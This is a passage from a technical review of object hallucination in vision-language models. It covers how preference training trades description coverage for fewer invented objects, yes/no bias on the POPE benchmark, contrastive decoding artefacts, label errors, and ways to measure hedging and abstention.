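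A model can also learn to stop at better places than a single global bias allows. Yue and colleagues trained LLaVA-1.5-7B to do this with selective EOS supervision, and Compagnoni and colleagues list the resulting model with a CHAIR of 5.1 percent and a Cover of 49.1 percent on AMBER. At the same Cover, interpolating between Lee's results for HA-DPO and CHAIR-DPO gives a CHAIR of about 6.1 percent on the stopping curve. By Lee's method, selective EOS supervision would therefore show a gain of about one point after controlling for stopping, even though its purpose is to change where captions end. The training left accuracy on questions about whether an object is present unchanged.

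A gain that remains after controlling for early stopping does not prove better grounding. RLAIF-V gains 3.58 points on AMBER, much more than one point, and its captions are long, so better stopping is unlikely to explain the gain. Testing whether RLAIF-V makes better use of the image requires a different method, such as swapping the image and checking whether RLAIF-V's preferences change.

### Evidence from other models

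Lee's single-author study covers one base model, one prompt and greedy decoding. Both COCO sets come from the same collection, so the second shows only that the result holds for new images of the same kind. Lee did not correct the intervals for the number of comparisons.

The measurements look careful. The scores match those from the public CHAIR and AMBER programs. RLAIF-V behaved slightly differently in Lee's software than in the original LLaVA code, so he ran it again in the original. Its gain after controlling for early stopping changed only from 4.26 to 4.15 points.

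There seems to be no published replication on a newer model, though other studies show that lower hallucination often comes with lower coverage. Compagnoni and colleagues also applied CHAIR-DPO to LLaVA-MORE-8B, which uses the newer language model Llama 3.1. With $\beta$ at 0.2, its AMBER CHAIR fell from 8.1 to 2.6 percent and its Cover from 53.2 to 49.7 percent. Without a stopping curve for LLaVA-MORE-8B, we cannot tell how much of that gain would remain at equal coverage.

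*Does Playing it Safe Count as Faithfulness?* found a similar link for methods that work during generation and need no training. It tested six of them on versions of LLaVA-1.5, LLaVA-NeXT and InstructBLIP with about seven billion parameters. The correlation was 0.73 between CHAIRs and recall on COCO, and 0.70 between Hal and Cover on AMBER. These correlations are partly due to VCD and M3ID, which made descriptions both fuller and less accurate. Two other methods, CAAC and CEI, reduced hallucination on COCO while preserving recall.

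Some preference-training methods also appear to avoid the loss of coverage. Compagnoni and colleagues list an AMBER CHAIR of 4.4 percent for mDPO and 4.1 percent for MFPO, both applied to LLaVA-1.5-7B. Cover is 52.4 percent with mDPO and 55.7 percent with MFPO, compared with 51.7 percent for the base model. If these figures are correct, both methods have a stopping share of zero, because the base model doesn't have to stop earlier to match their coverage. Lee did not test either method.

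The published results for many methods don't allow even a rough comparison. SENTINEL, for example, from *Mitigating Object Hallucinations via Sentence-Level Early Intervention* (2025), trains on pairs of alternative next sentences. It lowered the AMBER CHAIR of LLaVA-1.5-7B from 8.4 to 2.9 percent, but the main results omit Cover.

The closest thing to an independent check is *Contextualized Evaluation of Vision Language Models through Dynamic, Multi-turn Interactions* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which uses conversations instead of captions. An automated examiner questions a model about an image over several turns and chooses which objects to ask about, so the model can't avoid errors just by ending its description early. The study used 200 images to compare four mitigation methods, including SENTINEL on Qwen2.5-VL-7B (a 2025 model), with their base models. Only RLAIF-V consistently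 reduced hallucination. The other three did about as well as their base models or worse.

This fits Lee's finding that RLAIF-V keeps the largest gain at equal recall, but it isn't a replication, because Li and colleagues did not match coverage. Some of their questions are also about objects that are not in the image. RLAIF-V answers "no" more often than its base model, which would help it on those questions even if it were no better at recognizing what is in the image.

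## Which objects disappear, and whether the model sees better

RLAIF-V's COCO captions are slightly longer than those of its base model, LLaVA-1.5-7B, but name one fewer object category on average (2.2 instead of 3.2). Some of the missing categories were hallucinations, which the training is supposed to remove. Others were real objects, which the trained model may no longer recognise or may recognise but leave out.

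### Making the trained models write more

If a trained model misses objects only because it stops too early, making it continue should bring them back. Lee tested this with a negative EOS bias, whereas the stopping curve used a positive one. He subtracted up to 10 from the EOS token's score at every step, which makes stopping up to 22,000 times less likely relative to any other token. For each model, the table shows the setting with the highest COCO recall among those where fewer than 5 percent of captions reached the 512-token limit. The AMBER column uses the same rule, with Cover in place of COCO recall.

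| Model | Words | Object categories | Lost recall recovered (COCO) | Lost Cover recovered (AMBER) | Added mentions that name a new category |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLAIF-V | 93 → 98 | 2.16 → 2.17 | 2% | 17% | 6 of 93 |
| CHAIR-DPO | 78 → 117 | 2.06 → 2.13 | 9% | 24% | 38 of 989 |
| CSR | 75 → 90 | 2.17 → 2.21 | 4% | 8% | 19 of 529 |

About 96 percent of the added object mentions repeat a category already in the caption. For example, CHAIR-DPO's caption for one photograph was 82 words long and mentioned a person and a bicycle. The bias lengthened it to 132 words without adding a category, although the photograph also contains a handbag and a motorcycle, and the base model had mentioned both. RLAIF-V extended one caption with a sentence about a bride and groom enjoying their cake, after already mentioning the cake and the people.

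The result is most convincing for CHAIR-DPO, which added about two object mentions per caption but named almost no new objects. Even the strongest bias lengthened RLAIF-V's captions by only five words on average, so the test shows little about what a much longer RLAIF-V caption would contain. A second dog also counts as a repeat of the first, so the count can miss some new information.

HA-DPO, by contrast, had lost only 4.5 points of recall, and writing longer captions recovered 58 percent of that loss on COCO and 76 percent on AMBER. Its small loss of coverage therefore seems to come partly from stopping early. However, matching the base model's recall on COCO took a much stronger bias, and at that strength 61 percent of its captions hit the length limit.

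### Objects the base model still names

The base model's captions include many of the objects that the trained models leave out. When a COCO category is in the image but missing from the trained model's caption, the base model's caption includes it 47 percent of the time for RLAIF-V, 48 percent for CHAIR-DPO and 47 percent for CSR. On AMBER, which has a longer object list, the is only 15 to 18 percent.

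The base model might have guessed some of these objects from habit rather than from the image, so Lee compared the probabilities it gave to objects that only its own caption names. In randomly chosen pairs of one real and one invented object from this group, the base model gave the real one the higher probability 68 to 69 percent of the time. With a different image in the prompt, this fell to between 52 and 54 percent, close to chance. The base model therefore had some visual evidence for these objects, though not much.

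Training removed many more real objects from the captions than it added, by a rough estimate from the same numbers. RLAIF-V leaves out 31.6 percent of the annotated objects, and the base model names 47 percent of those, or about 15 percent of all annotated objects. But the base model's recall is only 12 points higher, so RLAIF-V must name some objects that the base model misses, about 3 percent of all annotated objects. For CHAIR-DPO and CSR, this figure is between 1 and 2 percent.

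Preference training removed more invented objects than real ones. On the held-out COCO images, only 39 to 42 percent of the categories that appeared in the base model's caption but not in the trained model's were real, compared with 73 percent of all categories in the base captions. In one photograph, the annotators marked only one COCO category, a truck. The base caption mentioned the truck, but also a car, a fire hydrant and a traffic light that weren't there. RLAIF-V's 82-word caption mentioned no COCO categories, so it avoided those three errors but also omitted the truck.

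### The same caption with the wrong image

A model can avoid invented objects by checking the image more carefully, or by avoiding words that are often wrong whatever the image shows. To tell these apart, Lee had the models score fixed captions instead of writing their own:

1. He took the base model's captions of 500 COCO images, which contain 3,177 mentions of real objects and 534 of invented ones.
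2. At the first token of each object word, he measured the log-probability under the trained model and subtracted the log-probability under the base model.
3. He averaged these differences separately for real and invented objects. Subtracting the second average from the first gives the selectivity, which is positive if training favours real objects.
4. He repeated the scoring with the same captions but a different image in the prompt.

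With $d_{\text{real}}$ and $d_{\text{inv}}$ for the two averages, the image dependence is

$$D=\big(d_{\text{real}}-d_{\text{inv}}\big)_{\text{true image}}-\big(d_{\text{real}}-d_{\text{inv}}\big)_{\text{wrong image}}$$

The text is identical in both runs, so a preference that comes only from the wording cancels out. Differences are in nats (natural-logarithm units), and one nat corresponds to a factor of about 2.7 in probability. The two probability columns below are for the true image, and brackets show 95 percent intervals.

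| Model | Probability of real objects | Probability of invented objects | Selectivity, true image | Selectivity, wrong image | Image dependence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLAIF-V | × 0.07 | × 0.001 | 4.21 | 0.85 | 3.36 (2.71 to 3.98) |
| CHAIR-DPO | × 0.97 | × 0.58 | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.00 (−0.08 to 0.07) |
| CSR | × 1.05 | × 0.76 | 0.32 | 0.51 | −0.20 (−0.28 to −0.12) |
| HA-DPO | × 0.97 | × 0.90 | 0.08 | 0.15 | −0.06 (−0.10 to −0.03) |

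RLAIF-V makes the words for real objects about 15 times less likely and those for invented objects about 1,000 times less likely. These are geometric means, and a few extreme words can dominate them. For example, if one word keeps its probability and another becomes 225 times less likely, the geometric mean is a factor of 15. The words were also the base model's first choices, so a model that only phrased its captions differently would give them lower probabilities too.

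Training shifts RLAIF-V's relative preference towards real objects by a factor of 67 when the model is given the true image, but by a factor of only 2.3 when it is given the wrong one. This is good evidence of better grounding, at least for the objects that the base model mentions. It doesn't show that RLAIF-V can detect anything the base model couldn't, because giving more weight to the same visual evidence could produce the same result. RLAIF-V also seems to need more evidence before it names an object, which would explain why real objects disappear along with invented ones.

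CHAIR-DPO favours the real objects equally strongly with either image. It can do this because invented objects probably concentrate in certain words and towards the end of captions, so a model can learn from text alone which words to make less likely, and where. This can still improve captions. If training makes the word "car" half as likely everywhere, the model will usually still mention an obvious car but will often leave out a doubtful one. This may be how CHAIR-DPO keeps an advantage over early stopping without using the image more than the base model does.

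CSR's preference for real objects is slightly weaker with the true image than with the wrong one, so training added no selectivity that depends on the image. HA-DPO hardly changes the probabilities. The test measures only what training added to the base model's use of the image, so these results don't show that the three models ignore it. The test also can't detect better recognition of objects that the base captions never mention.

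### Other evidence on the use of the image

Several studies of other models suggest that DPO can work without teaching a model to use the image. In *mDPO*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2024) trained the three-billion-parameter model Bunny-v1.0-3B on 10,000 preference pairs, then repeated the training with every image removed. On MMHal-Bench, the model trained without images scored about as well as the one trained with them, or slightly better. But ordinary DPO with images had raised the base model's score only from 2.11 to 2.28 out of 6, so there was little improvement that the images could have accounted for.

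*Contamination, Prior, or Evidence?* (2026) points out that, in models that read pathology slides, the DPO loss can fall even if the model learns only which answer is more plausible given the question. *P²-DPO* (2026) argues on theoretical grounds that pairs made by correcting text after it is generated give the vision-related parameters a weaker training signal than pairs that contrast visual evidence.

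There is less evidence from the model's internal representations. In *CHiP*, Fu, Huangfu and colleagues (2025) plotted LLaVA-1.6's representations of 150 images, each with an accurate and a hallucinated description. After DPO, the model still separated the two kinds of description poorly, although its hallucination rate on AMBER had fallen from 48.6 to 38.9 percent. But a three-dimensional plot of 150 samples can easily miss a difference that the model uses.

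In *Context Blindness in DPO*, Ko, Park and colleagues (2026) measured how much adding a helpful caption to the input strengthens a model's preference for the accurate response. The caption barely changed the preference in models trained with DPO or two of its variants. This finding has limited relevance here because the image was present in both cases and may have made the caption redundant.

However, preference training can improve the visual part of a model, but only if the developers let it change the image encoder. *RL makes MLLMs see better than SFT* (2025) compared DPO with supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example answers, and examined the image encoder separately from the language model. DPO's training signal focused more on the parts of the image relevant to the question, and the resulting encoder was better at locating objects.

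Using the image more doesn't guarantee fuller descriptions either. mDPO adds pairs in which the response stays the same and the image changes. It cut Bunny's CHAIR score on AMBER from 9.8 to 4.9 percent, but Cover also fell, from 75.6 to 67.4 percent. With ordinary DPO, CHAIR fell only to 7.9 percent and Cover only to 74.1 percent.

### Small, rare and unlabelled objects

Nobody seems to have measured whether the real objects that preference training removes from captions are mostly small, rare or near the edge of the picture. Lee counts the missing categories but doesn't sort them by size, rarity or position. COCO's annotators outlined the objects, so Lee's captions would be enough to compare the sizes and positions of the objects that remain in the captions with those that disappear.

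Small and rare objects are probably most at risk of disappearing from a model's descriptions, because DPO changes the probability of a doubtful word more than that of a near-certain one. *Why VLMs Miss Small Objects, and When Zooming In Is Safe* (2026) attributes missed objects partly to the few visual tokens that each small object receives. In the images collected for *MINER* (2026), the median rare object's bounding box covers 0.65 percent of the picture. LLaVA-1.5's image encoder divides a picture into 576 patches, so an object of that size would fill about four of them. *Seeing Clearly, Reasoning Confidently* (2026) cites earlier findings that vision-language models do much worse on rare object categories than on common ones. These findings concern what models find difficult before preference training, so they support only a guess about what training removes.

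*Beyond Saying Less* (Long, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) provides more direct evidence that the labels used in training affect which objects a model names. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B with reinforcement learning that rewards naming real objects and penalises naming invented ones. They did this once with COCO's labels and once with their own list of 160 kinds of object, and measured the model's coverage of both lists.

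| Labels used in training | Coverage of COCO objects | Coverage of the 160-object list |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 64.3% | 50.5% |
| COCO | 78.8% | 52.0% |
| 160-object list | 73.7% | 69.6% |

Training with COCO labels raised coverage of COCO objects by 14.5 points but coverage of the longer list by only 1.5. An average of 2.7 object mentions per response could be checked against the COCO labels, compared with 5.1 against the longer list, and many correct mentions therefore earned no reward. CHAIR-DPO also judges captions by COCO's categories, so correctly naming an object outside them, such as a lamp post, can't help a caption win.

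The same study shows that plain DPO doesn't always make a model name fewer objects. On the 160-object list, DPO raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B's caption score from 64.2 to 70.0 percent. This score is the harmonic mean of coverage and one minus the hallucination rate, so even a model with no hallucinations would need coverage of at least $0.70/(2-0.70)$, or 53.8 percent, to reach 70.0. Coverage must therefore have risen from the base model's 50.5 percent. Wang and colleagues report a similar result for LLaVA-1.5-7B, where plain DPO lowered AMBER's CHAIR from 7.4 to 6.5 percent and raised Cover from 51.8 to 55.1 percent.

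## Answering no more often to yes/no questions

A model can avoid errors when describing an image by leaving objects out. When asked whether the image contains a particular object, it can instead answer "no" whenever it is uncertain. This can raise or lower its score, depending on how often it answered "no" before.

### How POPE works

The most common test of this kind is POPE, short for Polling-based Object Probing Evaluation, which Li, Du and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models*. They took 500 COCO images and wrote six questions about each, all of the form "Is there a chair in the image?" Three of the six name an object that annotators marked in the image, so the correct answer is "yes". The other three name an absent object. POPE has three splits, which differ only in the choice of absent objects:

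- The random split uses any COCO objects that are not in the image.
- The popular split uses the most common objects in the dataset that this image lacks.
- The adversarial split uses absent objects that often appear together with those in the image, such as a refrigerator for a kitchen without one.

Neuhaus and Hein (2025) point out in *RePOPE* that the 1,500 questions about present objects are identical in all three splits. Any difference in a model's score between splits therefore comes from the 1,500 questions about absent objects.

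The main score is F1, which here combines the share of "yes" answers that are correct with the share of present objects that the model confirms. Li and colleagues also report the yes ratio, the share of questions the model answers with "yes". Several early models answered "yes" to almost everything. MultiModal-GPT did so on practically every question, which gave it an accuracy of 50 percent and an F1 of 66.7 percent. A model that always answered "no" would have the same accuracy but an F1 of 0, so F1 penalizes a bias toward "no" much more than a bias toward "yes".

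This also weakens Li and colleagues' argument that POPE gives stable scores however the question is worded. They tried four wordings, and the F1 of an early LLaVA model stayed between 66.7 and 68.7 percent. But a model that always answers "yes" scores about the same, so the wording had little chance to make a difference.

### Discrimination and threshold

A model's answers depend on its discrimination, meaning how well it tells present objects from absent ones, and on its threshold, meaning how much evidence it needs before it says "yes". Training can change either. Suppose a model answers 100 questions, 50 of them about objects that are present, and training makes it more cautious:

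| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Present objects confirmed | 40 | 35 |
| Present objects missed | 10 | 15 |
| False "yes" answers | 6 | 3 |
| Absent objects correctly denied | 44 | 47 |
| Accuracy | 84% | 82% |
| Yes ratio | 46% | 38% |
| F1 | 83% | 80% |

The model gives half as many false "yes" answers, three fewer than before, but it misses five more objects, so its accuracy falls. Counting only the false "yes" answers would make this look like a large reduction in hallucination.

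Signal detection theory offers a way to separate the two effects. It assumes that an observer says "yes" whenever the evidence exceeds a threshold. Let $H$ be the share of present objects that the model confirms, $F$ the share of absent objects that it wrongly confirms, and $z$ the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) gives the standard formulas:

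$$d'=z(H)-z(F)\qquad c=-\tfrac{1}{2}\big[z(H)+z(F)\big]$$

Here $d'$ measures discrimination and $c$ measures the threshold for answering "yes". A positive $c$ means the model leans towards "no". In the example, $d'$ rises from 2.02 to 2.08 with training, while $c$ rises from 0.17 to 0.52. The model has become more cautious but hardly any better at telling present from absent objects.

Many papers report only accuracy $A$ and the yes ratio $Y$. Because half of POPE's questions are about present objects, these two numbers are enough to recover the others:

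$$H=A+Y-\tfrac{1}{2}\qquad F=Y-A+\tfrac{1}{2}$$

### What happens after preference training

Lee ran POPE on LLaVA-1.5-7B and the four trained versions whose captions he had analysed. All figures are percentages. The last two columns are calculated from his results using the formulas above.

| Model | Accuracy (random) | Yes ratio (random) | Accuracy (adversarial) | Yes ratio (adversarial) | Present objects confirmed | False "yes" rate (adversarial) |
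|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 88.4 | 40.6 | 85.1 | 43.9 | 79.0 | 8.8 |
| RLAIF-V | 82.8 | 33.5 | 81.7 | 34.6 | 66.3 | 2.9 |
| CHAIR-DPO | 87.7 | 39.4 | 84.8 | 42.3 | 77.1 | 7.5 |
| CSR | 88.4 | 40.4 | 85.1 | 43.7 | 78.8 | 8.6 |
| HA-DPO | 86.6 | 38.2 | 83.7 | 41.2 | 74.9 | 7.5 |

The base model already answers "no" too often, and RLAIF-V does so much more. It makes a third as many false "yes" errors on the adversarial split, but it misses 34 percent of the objects that are present, up from 21 percent. Its accuracy drops by 5.6 points on the random split, 4.9 on the popular split and 3.4 on the adversarial split. The loss is smallest on the adversarial split because the base model makes the most false "yes" errors there, so answering "no" more often prevents more of them.

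To find out whether anything besides the threshold had changed, Lee shifted the base model to each trained model's yes ratio. The shifted base model says "yes" when

$$\log\frac{p(\text{yes})}{p(\text{no})}+k>0$$

where $k$ is one constant for all questions. As with the stopping curve, he chose $k$ and compared the models on separate halves of the images. Both models had to choose between "yes" and "no", so refusing to answer was not an option.

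For all four trained models and all three splits, the shifted base model's accuracy was within 0.8 points of the trained model's, and the two gave the same answer to 94 to 99 percent of the questions. RLAIF-V's accuracy was 0.1 to 0.2 points below the shifted base model's, a difference that could easily be chance. On the adversarial split, the two disagreed on 3.5 percent of the questions, or about 105 of 3,000. Because their accuracy was almost equal, RLAIF-V must have been right on roughly half of those.

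The shifted base model is a better check than $d'$, which assumes that the evidence is equally spread out for present and absent objects. With its threshold shifted, the base model does just as well as RLAIF-V on the adversarial split, even though RLAIF-V has a slightly higher $d'$ (2.32 versus 2.16). The difference in $d'$ probably arises because that assumption fails.

RLAIF-V shows no advantage here, which is a little surprising because its choice of object words in captions depends more on the image than the base model's does. Perhaps what it learned about writing descriptions doesn't carry over to one-word answers.

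CHAIR-DPO and CSR each lost about 15 points of recall in captions, but on POPE they confirm nearly as many present objects as the base model. This suggests that they would still recognise many of the objects they leave out of captions if asked about them. The evidence is indirect, because nobody seems to have asked these models about the specific objects missing from their own captions. Still, a stable POPE score is weak evidence that a model's descriptions are as detailed as before.

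Preference training doesn't always make models say "no" more often. In Lee's tests, POVID raised the yes ratio on the adversarial split from 43.9 to 48.3 percent. Neuhaus and Hein tested a newer model, InternVL2.5-26B, and its MPO version, which had an extra stage of preference training. Averaged over the three splits, the yes ratio rose from 54.0 percent in the original to 58.3 percent in the MPO version, and accuracy fell from 89.5 to 87.6 percent. The original already leaned towards "yes", so a further shift that way went along with lower accuracy.

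### Gains from saying "yes" more often

If a base model says "no" too often, anything that makes it say "yes" more often can raise its accuracy. Yin, Si and Wang (2025) argue in *The Mirage of Performance Gains* that this explains much of the success of contrastive decoding on POPE. Contrastive decoding changes how a model picks tokens and needs no training. The best-known version, visual contrastive decoding (VCD), runs the model on the original image $v$ and on a noisy copy $v'$, then scores each token $y$ by

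$$(1+\alpha)\,\ell(y\mid v)-\alpha\,\ell(y\mid v')$$

where $\ell$ is the model's ordinary score and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the correction. The idea is that the noisy copy brings out hallucinations, which the subtraction then removes.

Yin and colleagues found that the noisy copy mostly makes the model favour "no". On the random split, LLaVA-1.5-7B answered "yes" to 39.2 percent of the questions with the original images and 28.2 percent with noisy ones. Subtracting scores that favour "no" pushes the result towards "yes". For example, if "no" leads by 0.5 with the original image and by 1.5 with the noisy one, an $\alpha$ of 1 gives "no" a lead of $2\times0.5-1.5=-0.5$, so the answer changes to "yes".

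They then tried two adjustments that have nothing to do with hallucination. One adds "Answer Yes if possible" to the prompt. The other changes the answer to "yes" whenever the probabilities of "yes" and "no" differ by less than a fixed amount. These are the results for LLaVA-1.5-7B, in percent, with SID as a second contrastive method:

| Method | Accuracy (random) | Yes ratio (random) | Accuracy (adversarial) | Yes ratio (adversarial) |
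|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 87.1 | 39.2 | 83.6 | 42.6 |
| VCD | 88.6 | 46.4 | 81.9 | 53.1 |
| SID | 87.9 | 42.4 | 82.3 | 47.9 |
| Prompt asking for "yes" | 87.6 | 40.2 | 83.7 | 44.0 |
| "Yes" in close cases | 89.6 | 44.2 | 83.6 | 50.1 |

Choosing "yes" in close cases beats VCD on both splits. VCD was meant to reduce hallucination, but by the formulas above, it raises the false "yes" rate on the random split from 2.1 to 7.8 percent. Its accuracy there still improves because it confirms more of the objects that are present. On the adversarial split, where false "yes" answers are more common even without VCD, its accuracy falls. On questions about images from another dataset, GQA, the base model already said "yes" 54.0 percent of the time. VCD raised that to 63.3 percent, and accuracy fell from 80.9 to 78.0 percent.

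Some papers test contrastive decoding with sampling instead of greedy decoding, where it can also gain accuracy by discarding unlikely tokens. VCD discards every token whose probability is below a fraction $\beta$ of the most probable token's. In one example from Yin and colleagues, the model gives the correct answer, "no", a probability of 91.2 percent and "yes" 8.8 percent. Sampling would produce the wrong answer about one time in 11. With $\beta$ at 0.1, the value Lee used in his VCD tests, the cutoff is 9.1 percent, so VCD discards "yes" and the model always answers "no", as it would under greedy decoding.

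Using only this cutoff, without contrasting images, improved accuracy on GQA questions by 1.2 to 1.6 points across three models and three splits. The full VCD method improved it by 1.3 to 2.8 points. Yin and colleagues say the cutoff accounts for nearly all of the gain, but in their results it accounts for half to nine tenths.

Their broader conclusion, that the gains are entirely unrelated to reducing hallucination, also goes a little further than the data, because they did not compare methods at equal yes ratios. For Qwen-VL, VCD was 0.3 to 0.4 points more accurate than the prompt asking for "yes", with a slightly lower yes ratio on every split. However, that difference in accuracy is only about ten questions per split, and VCD didn't help with captions either, raising CHAIRs from 21.6 to 25.4 percent with greedy decoding.

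### The same model can lean either way

The effect of a shift towards "no" on accuracy depends on the base model's yes ratio, and published ratios for the same model differ. *CAST* (2026), which uses captions to steer the model's attention over the image, reports confusion counts for LLaVA-1.5-7B on the popular split. They imply a base yes ratio of 54.5 percent, compared with 41.8 percent in Lee's tests. *CAST* cut false "yes" answers from 274 to 120 and increased missed objects from 140 to 223, so accuracy rose from 86.2 to 88.6 percent. The same shift might have lowered accuracy if the base model had leaned towards "no". Discrimination may have improved too, since $d'$ rose from 2.2 to 2.4, but only a comparison at equal yes ratios could confirm this.

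Such differences may come from how the test software reads the answer. *Token-Set Choice Confounds POPE* (Jayakumar and Thilak, 2026) examines a shortcut that compares the scores of two tokens, "yes" and "no" in lower case without a preceding space. LLaVA-1.5-7B never generated either token in 9,000 questions, because it writes "Yes" and "No" with a capital letter and a preceding space. On the adversarial split, the shortcut counted 924 of the model's 1,644 "no" answers as "yes". This raised the apparent yes ratio from 45.2 to 76.0 percent and lowered F1 from 82.2 to 76.1 percent, with no change in the model's answers.

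That 6.1-point difference is larger than the gain on the adversarial split in five of the six papers Jayakumar and Thilak surveyed. None of the six states how the answers were read, so there is no evidence that any of them used the faulty shortcut. Jayakumar and Thilak also ran the model at reduced numerical precision, so their scores aren't directly comparable with other papers' baselines.

### Wrong labels and easy questions

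POPE's labels contain errors, mostly among the questions labelled "yes". Neuhaus and Hein rechecked all 500 images and found that 9.3 percent of the "yes" labels were wrong because the object was absent, and another 13.8 percent were debatable. Of the "no" labels, 1.7 percent were wrong and 4.3 percent were debatable. POPE therefore counts some correct "no" answers as missed objects. Lee used the original questions, so some of RLAIF-V's additional "misses" may have been correct.

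Correcting the labels changed how the models ranked by F1. InternVL2.5-26B, which answered yes to 54.0 percent of the original questions, fell from first to tenth of 17. InternVL2.5-78B, which answered yes to 43.7 percent, rose from twelfth to second.

For newer systems, label errors can account for most of the apparent mistakes. In *SpecLook* (2026), 234 answers that the method gave after a single look at the image were marked wrong. With the corrected labels, 137 of them were right, and another 41 were answers to questions that *RePOPE* removes as ambiguous. The absent objects in the questions may also be too easy to rule out. In *What Makes "Good" Distractors for Object Hallucination Evaluation in Large Vision-Language Models?*, Xie, Xiao and colleagues (2025) chose more misleading ones, for example by using CLIP to find those that best match the image. They report that precision fell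 by 9 to 23 percent across recent models.

### What a POPE report needs

Lee recommends reporting accuracy together with the yes ratio. Both should appear for each split, because an average can hide a gain on the random split and a loss on the adversarial one. With the corrected labels, it is better to give the four counts of right and wrong "yes" and "no" answers, because only about 43 percent of the remaining questions have the answer "yes". A yes ratio of 50 percent is therefore no longer balanced, and the formulas for $H$ and $F$ no longer apply.

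The base model and the trained model need to run with the same prompt, decoding method, numerical precision and way of reading answers, and the paper should state all four. Yin and colleagues also ask for the number of correct answers that a method turns into wrong ones. A paper that claims a model has become better at telling present from absent objects should also show that the model beats its base model at the same yes ratio.

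## Hedging, vaguer words and refusals of answerable questions

A cautious model can answer "no" more often to yes/no questions, but it has more options in a free reply. If it mistakes a cat in a photograph for a dog, it can weaken the claim ("possibly a dog"), use a less specific word ("an animal") or decline to answer ("I can't tell what this is").

Hallucination scores treat these replies differently. CHAIR looks up words in a table, so it counts "possibly a dog" as a wrong object, just as it does "a dog". A hedge improves the score only when the judge reads whole sentences and accepts tentative claims. "An animal" passes both CHAIR and VALOR-Eval's faithfulness score. The refusal names no object, so neither method penalizes it.

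Vague wording also makes Lee's recall figures harder to interpret. If a trained model writes "animal" where its base model wrote "dog", the dog counts as a missing object. So some of the recall loss for RLAIF-V, CHAIR-DPO and CSR could come from vaguer words rather than omissions, and a count of object categories can't separate the two.

### Measuring vagueness and hedging

One simple measure of specificity is how many possibilities a word rules out. Of COCO's 80 object categories, 10 are animals. If a word leaves $k$ of the 80 open, its specificity in bits is

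$$\log_2\frac{80}{k}$$

"Dog" fits one category and scores 6.3 bits, "animal" fits ten and scores 3, and "something" fits every category and scores 0. Comparing the average score of the correct mentions in a model's captions before and after training would show whether the model had become vaguer. The measure is rough because it treats all categories as equally likely.

The simplest way to measure hedging is to count words such as "possibly" and "might". *Uncertainty-Based Abstention in LLMs Improves Safety and Reduces Hallucinations* (2024) did this for text-only language models. Their responses to unanswerable questions contained more hedge words on average. Refusing whenever a response contained many hedges would have caught about half of the unanswerable questions and wrongly refused 10 percent of the answerable ones.

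Hedges help a reader only if hedged claims are wrong more often than unhedged ones. If 40 percent of a model's hedged claims are wrong but only 5 percent of its unhedged claims are, "possibly" is a useful warning. If training teaches the model to add "possibly" indiscriminately, the two error rates converge and the word no longer helps the reader tell which claims to doubt. A count of hedges should therefore be reported with the error rates of both hedged and unhedged claims.

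Hedging can also reduce users' trust in a model. Blind and low-vision people told Huh and colleagues in interviews that expressions of uncertainty affected how much they believed an answer. GPT-4V and human experts often mentioned poor image quality. Google's Gemini mentioned it less often, and the blind and low-vision users trusted its short answers, although sighted people who could see the images rated them as significantly less correct.

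### Counting refusals

Refusals are easier to count than hedges, but the total can be misleading. In a hypothetical test of 100 questions, 70 can be answered from the image. A model answers all 100 before training but declines 45 afterwards, including 12 that it used to get right.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Answerable, right | 49 | 37 |
| Answerable, wrong | 21 | 12 |
| Answerable, declined | 0 | 21 |
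| Unanswerable, answered anyway | 30 | 6 |
| Unanswerable, declined | 0 | 24 |

Wrong answers fall from 51 to 18, and accuracy on the questions the model attempts rises from 49 to 67 percent. Four other measures give a fuller picture:

- Abstention precision is the share of refusals that were justified, here 24 of 45, or 53 percent.
- Abstention recall is the share of unanswerable questions that the model declines, here 24 of 30, or 80 percent.
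- Accuracy on answerable questions counts a refusal as a failure. It falls from 70 percent to 37 of 70, or 53 percent.
- The over-abstention rate is the share of answerable questions that the model declines, here 21 of 70, or 30 percent.

The model has also lost 12 of its 49 right answers, about a quarter. *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026) proposes a fixed budget for this loss. Within the budget, the model should decline as many unanswerable questions as possible. A budget of 5 percent would have allowed the model to lose at most 2 right answers.

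Training should also do better than withholding the answers the model is least confident about. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026), a study of text-only models, compares each trained model with a confidence threshold set so that the same share of questions is answered. In the example, the original model would withhold its 45 least confident answers. If more than 37 of the other 55 were right, the threshold would beat the training. Lee's stopping curve applies the same reasoning to captions.

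### When a refusal is the better answer

Under ordinary accuracy scoring, a wrong answer costs no more than a refusal, so guessing always pays. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, suggest telling the model a confidence threshold $t$ and scoring it accordingly. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses $t/(1-t)$ points. If the model has a chance $p$ of being right, its expected score for answering is

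$$p-(1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t}$$

which is positive exactly when $p>t$. With $t$ at 0.75, a wrong answer costs 3 points, so the model should answer only if it is more than 75 percent sure.

Under this rule, declining the 24 unanswerable questions in the example raises the score at any threshold above zero. The original model was right on 12 of the 21 answerable questions that it later declined, or 57 percent, so declining those raises the score only if the threshold is above 57 percent. At a threshold of 50 percent, the model's total score rises from −2 to 19 points, but it would have reached 22 if the model had kept answering those 21 questions.

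The right threshold for answering depends on what the user stands to lose. A guess that is right six times in ten may be good enough for someone asking about the colour of a shirt, but someone asking about the dose on a medicine bottle should get a refusal instead, preferably one that helps them get the answer another way. When GPT-4V declined to answer in the study by Huh and colleagues, it often explained what was wrong with the photograph or suggested how to take a better one.

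If a question rests on a mistake, correcting the mistake is more helpful than refusing to answer. *Reducing Hallucination in Vision-Language Models via Stage-wise Preference Optimization under Distribution Shift* (Xu, 2026) includes false-premise questions in its training data for this reason.

### People disagree about what is answerable

Abstention precision and recall require someone to decide which questions are answerable, and people often disagree. Of the 600 questions from blind and low-vision people in the study by Huh and colleagues, crowd workers had marked 230 as unanswerable by majority vote. Expert describers nevertheless answered 99 of the 230, and declined 61 of the other 370. The two groups therefore disagreed on 160 questions, or 27 percent. (The paper puts their agreement at 52 percent, but its counts imply 73.)

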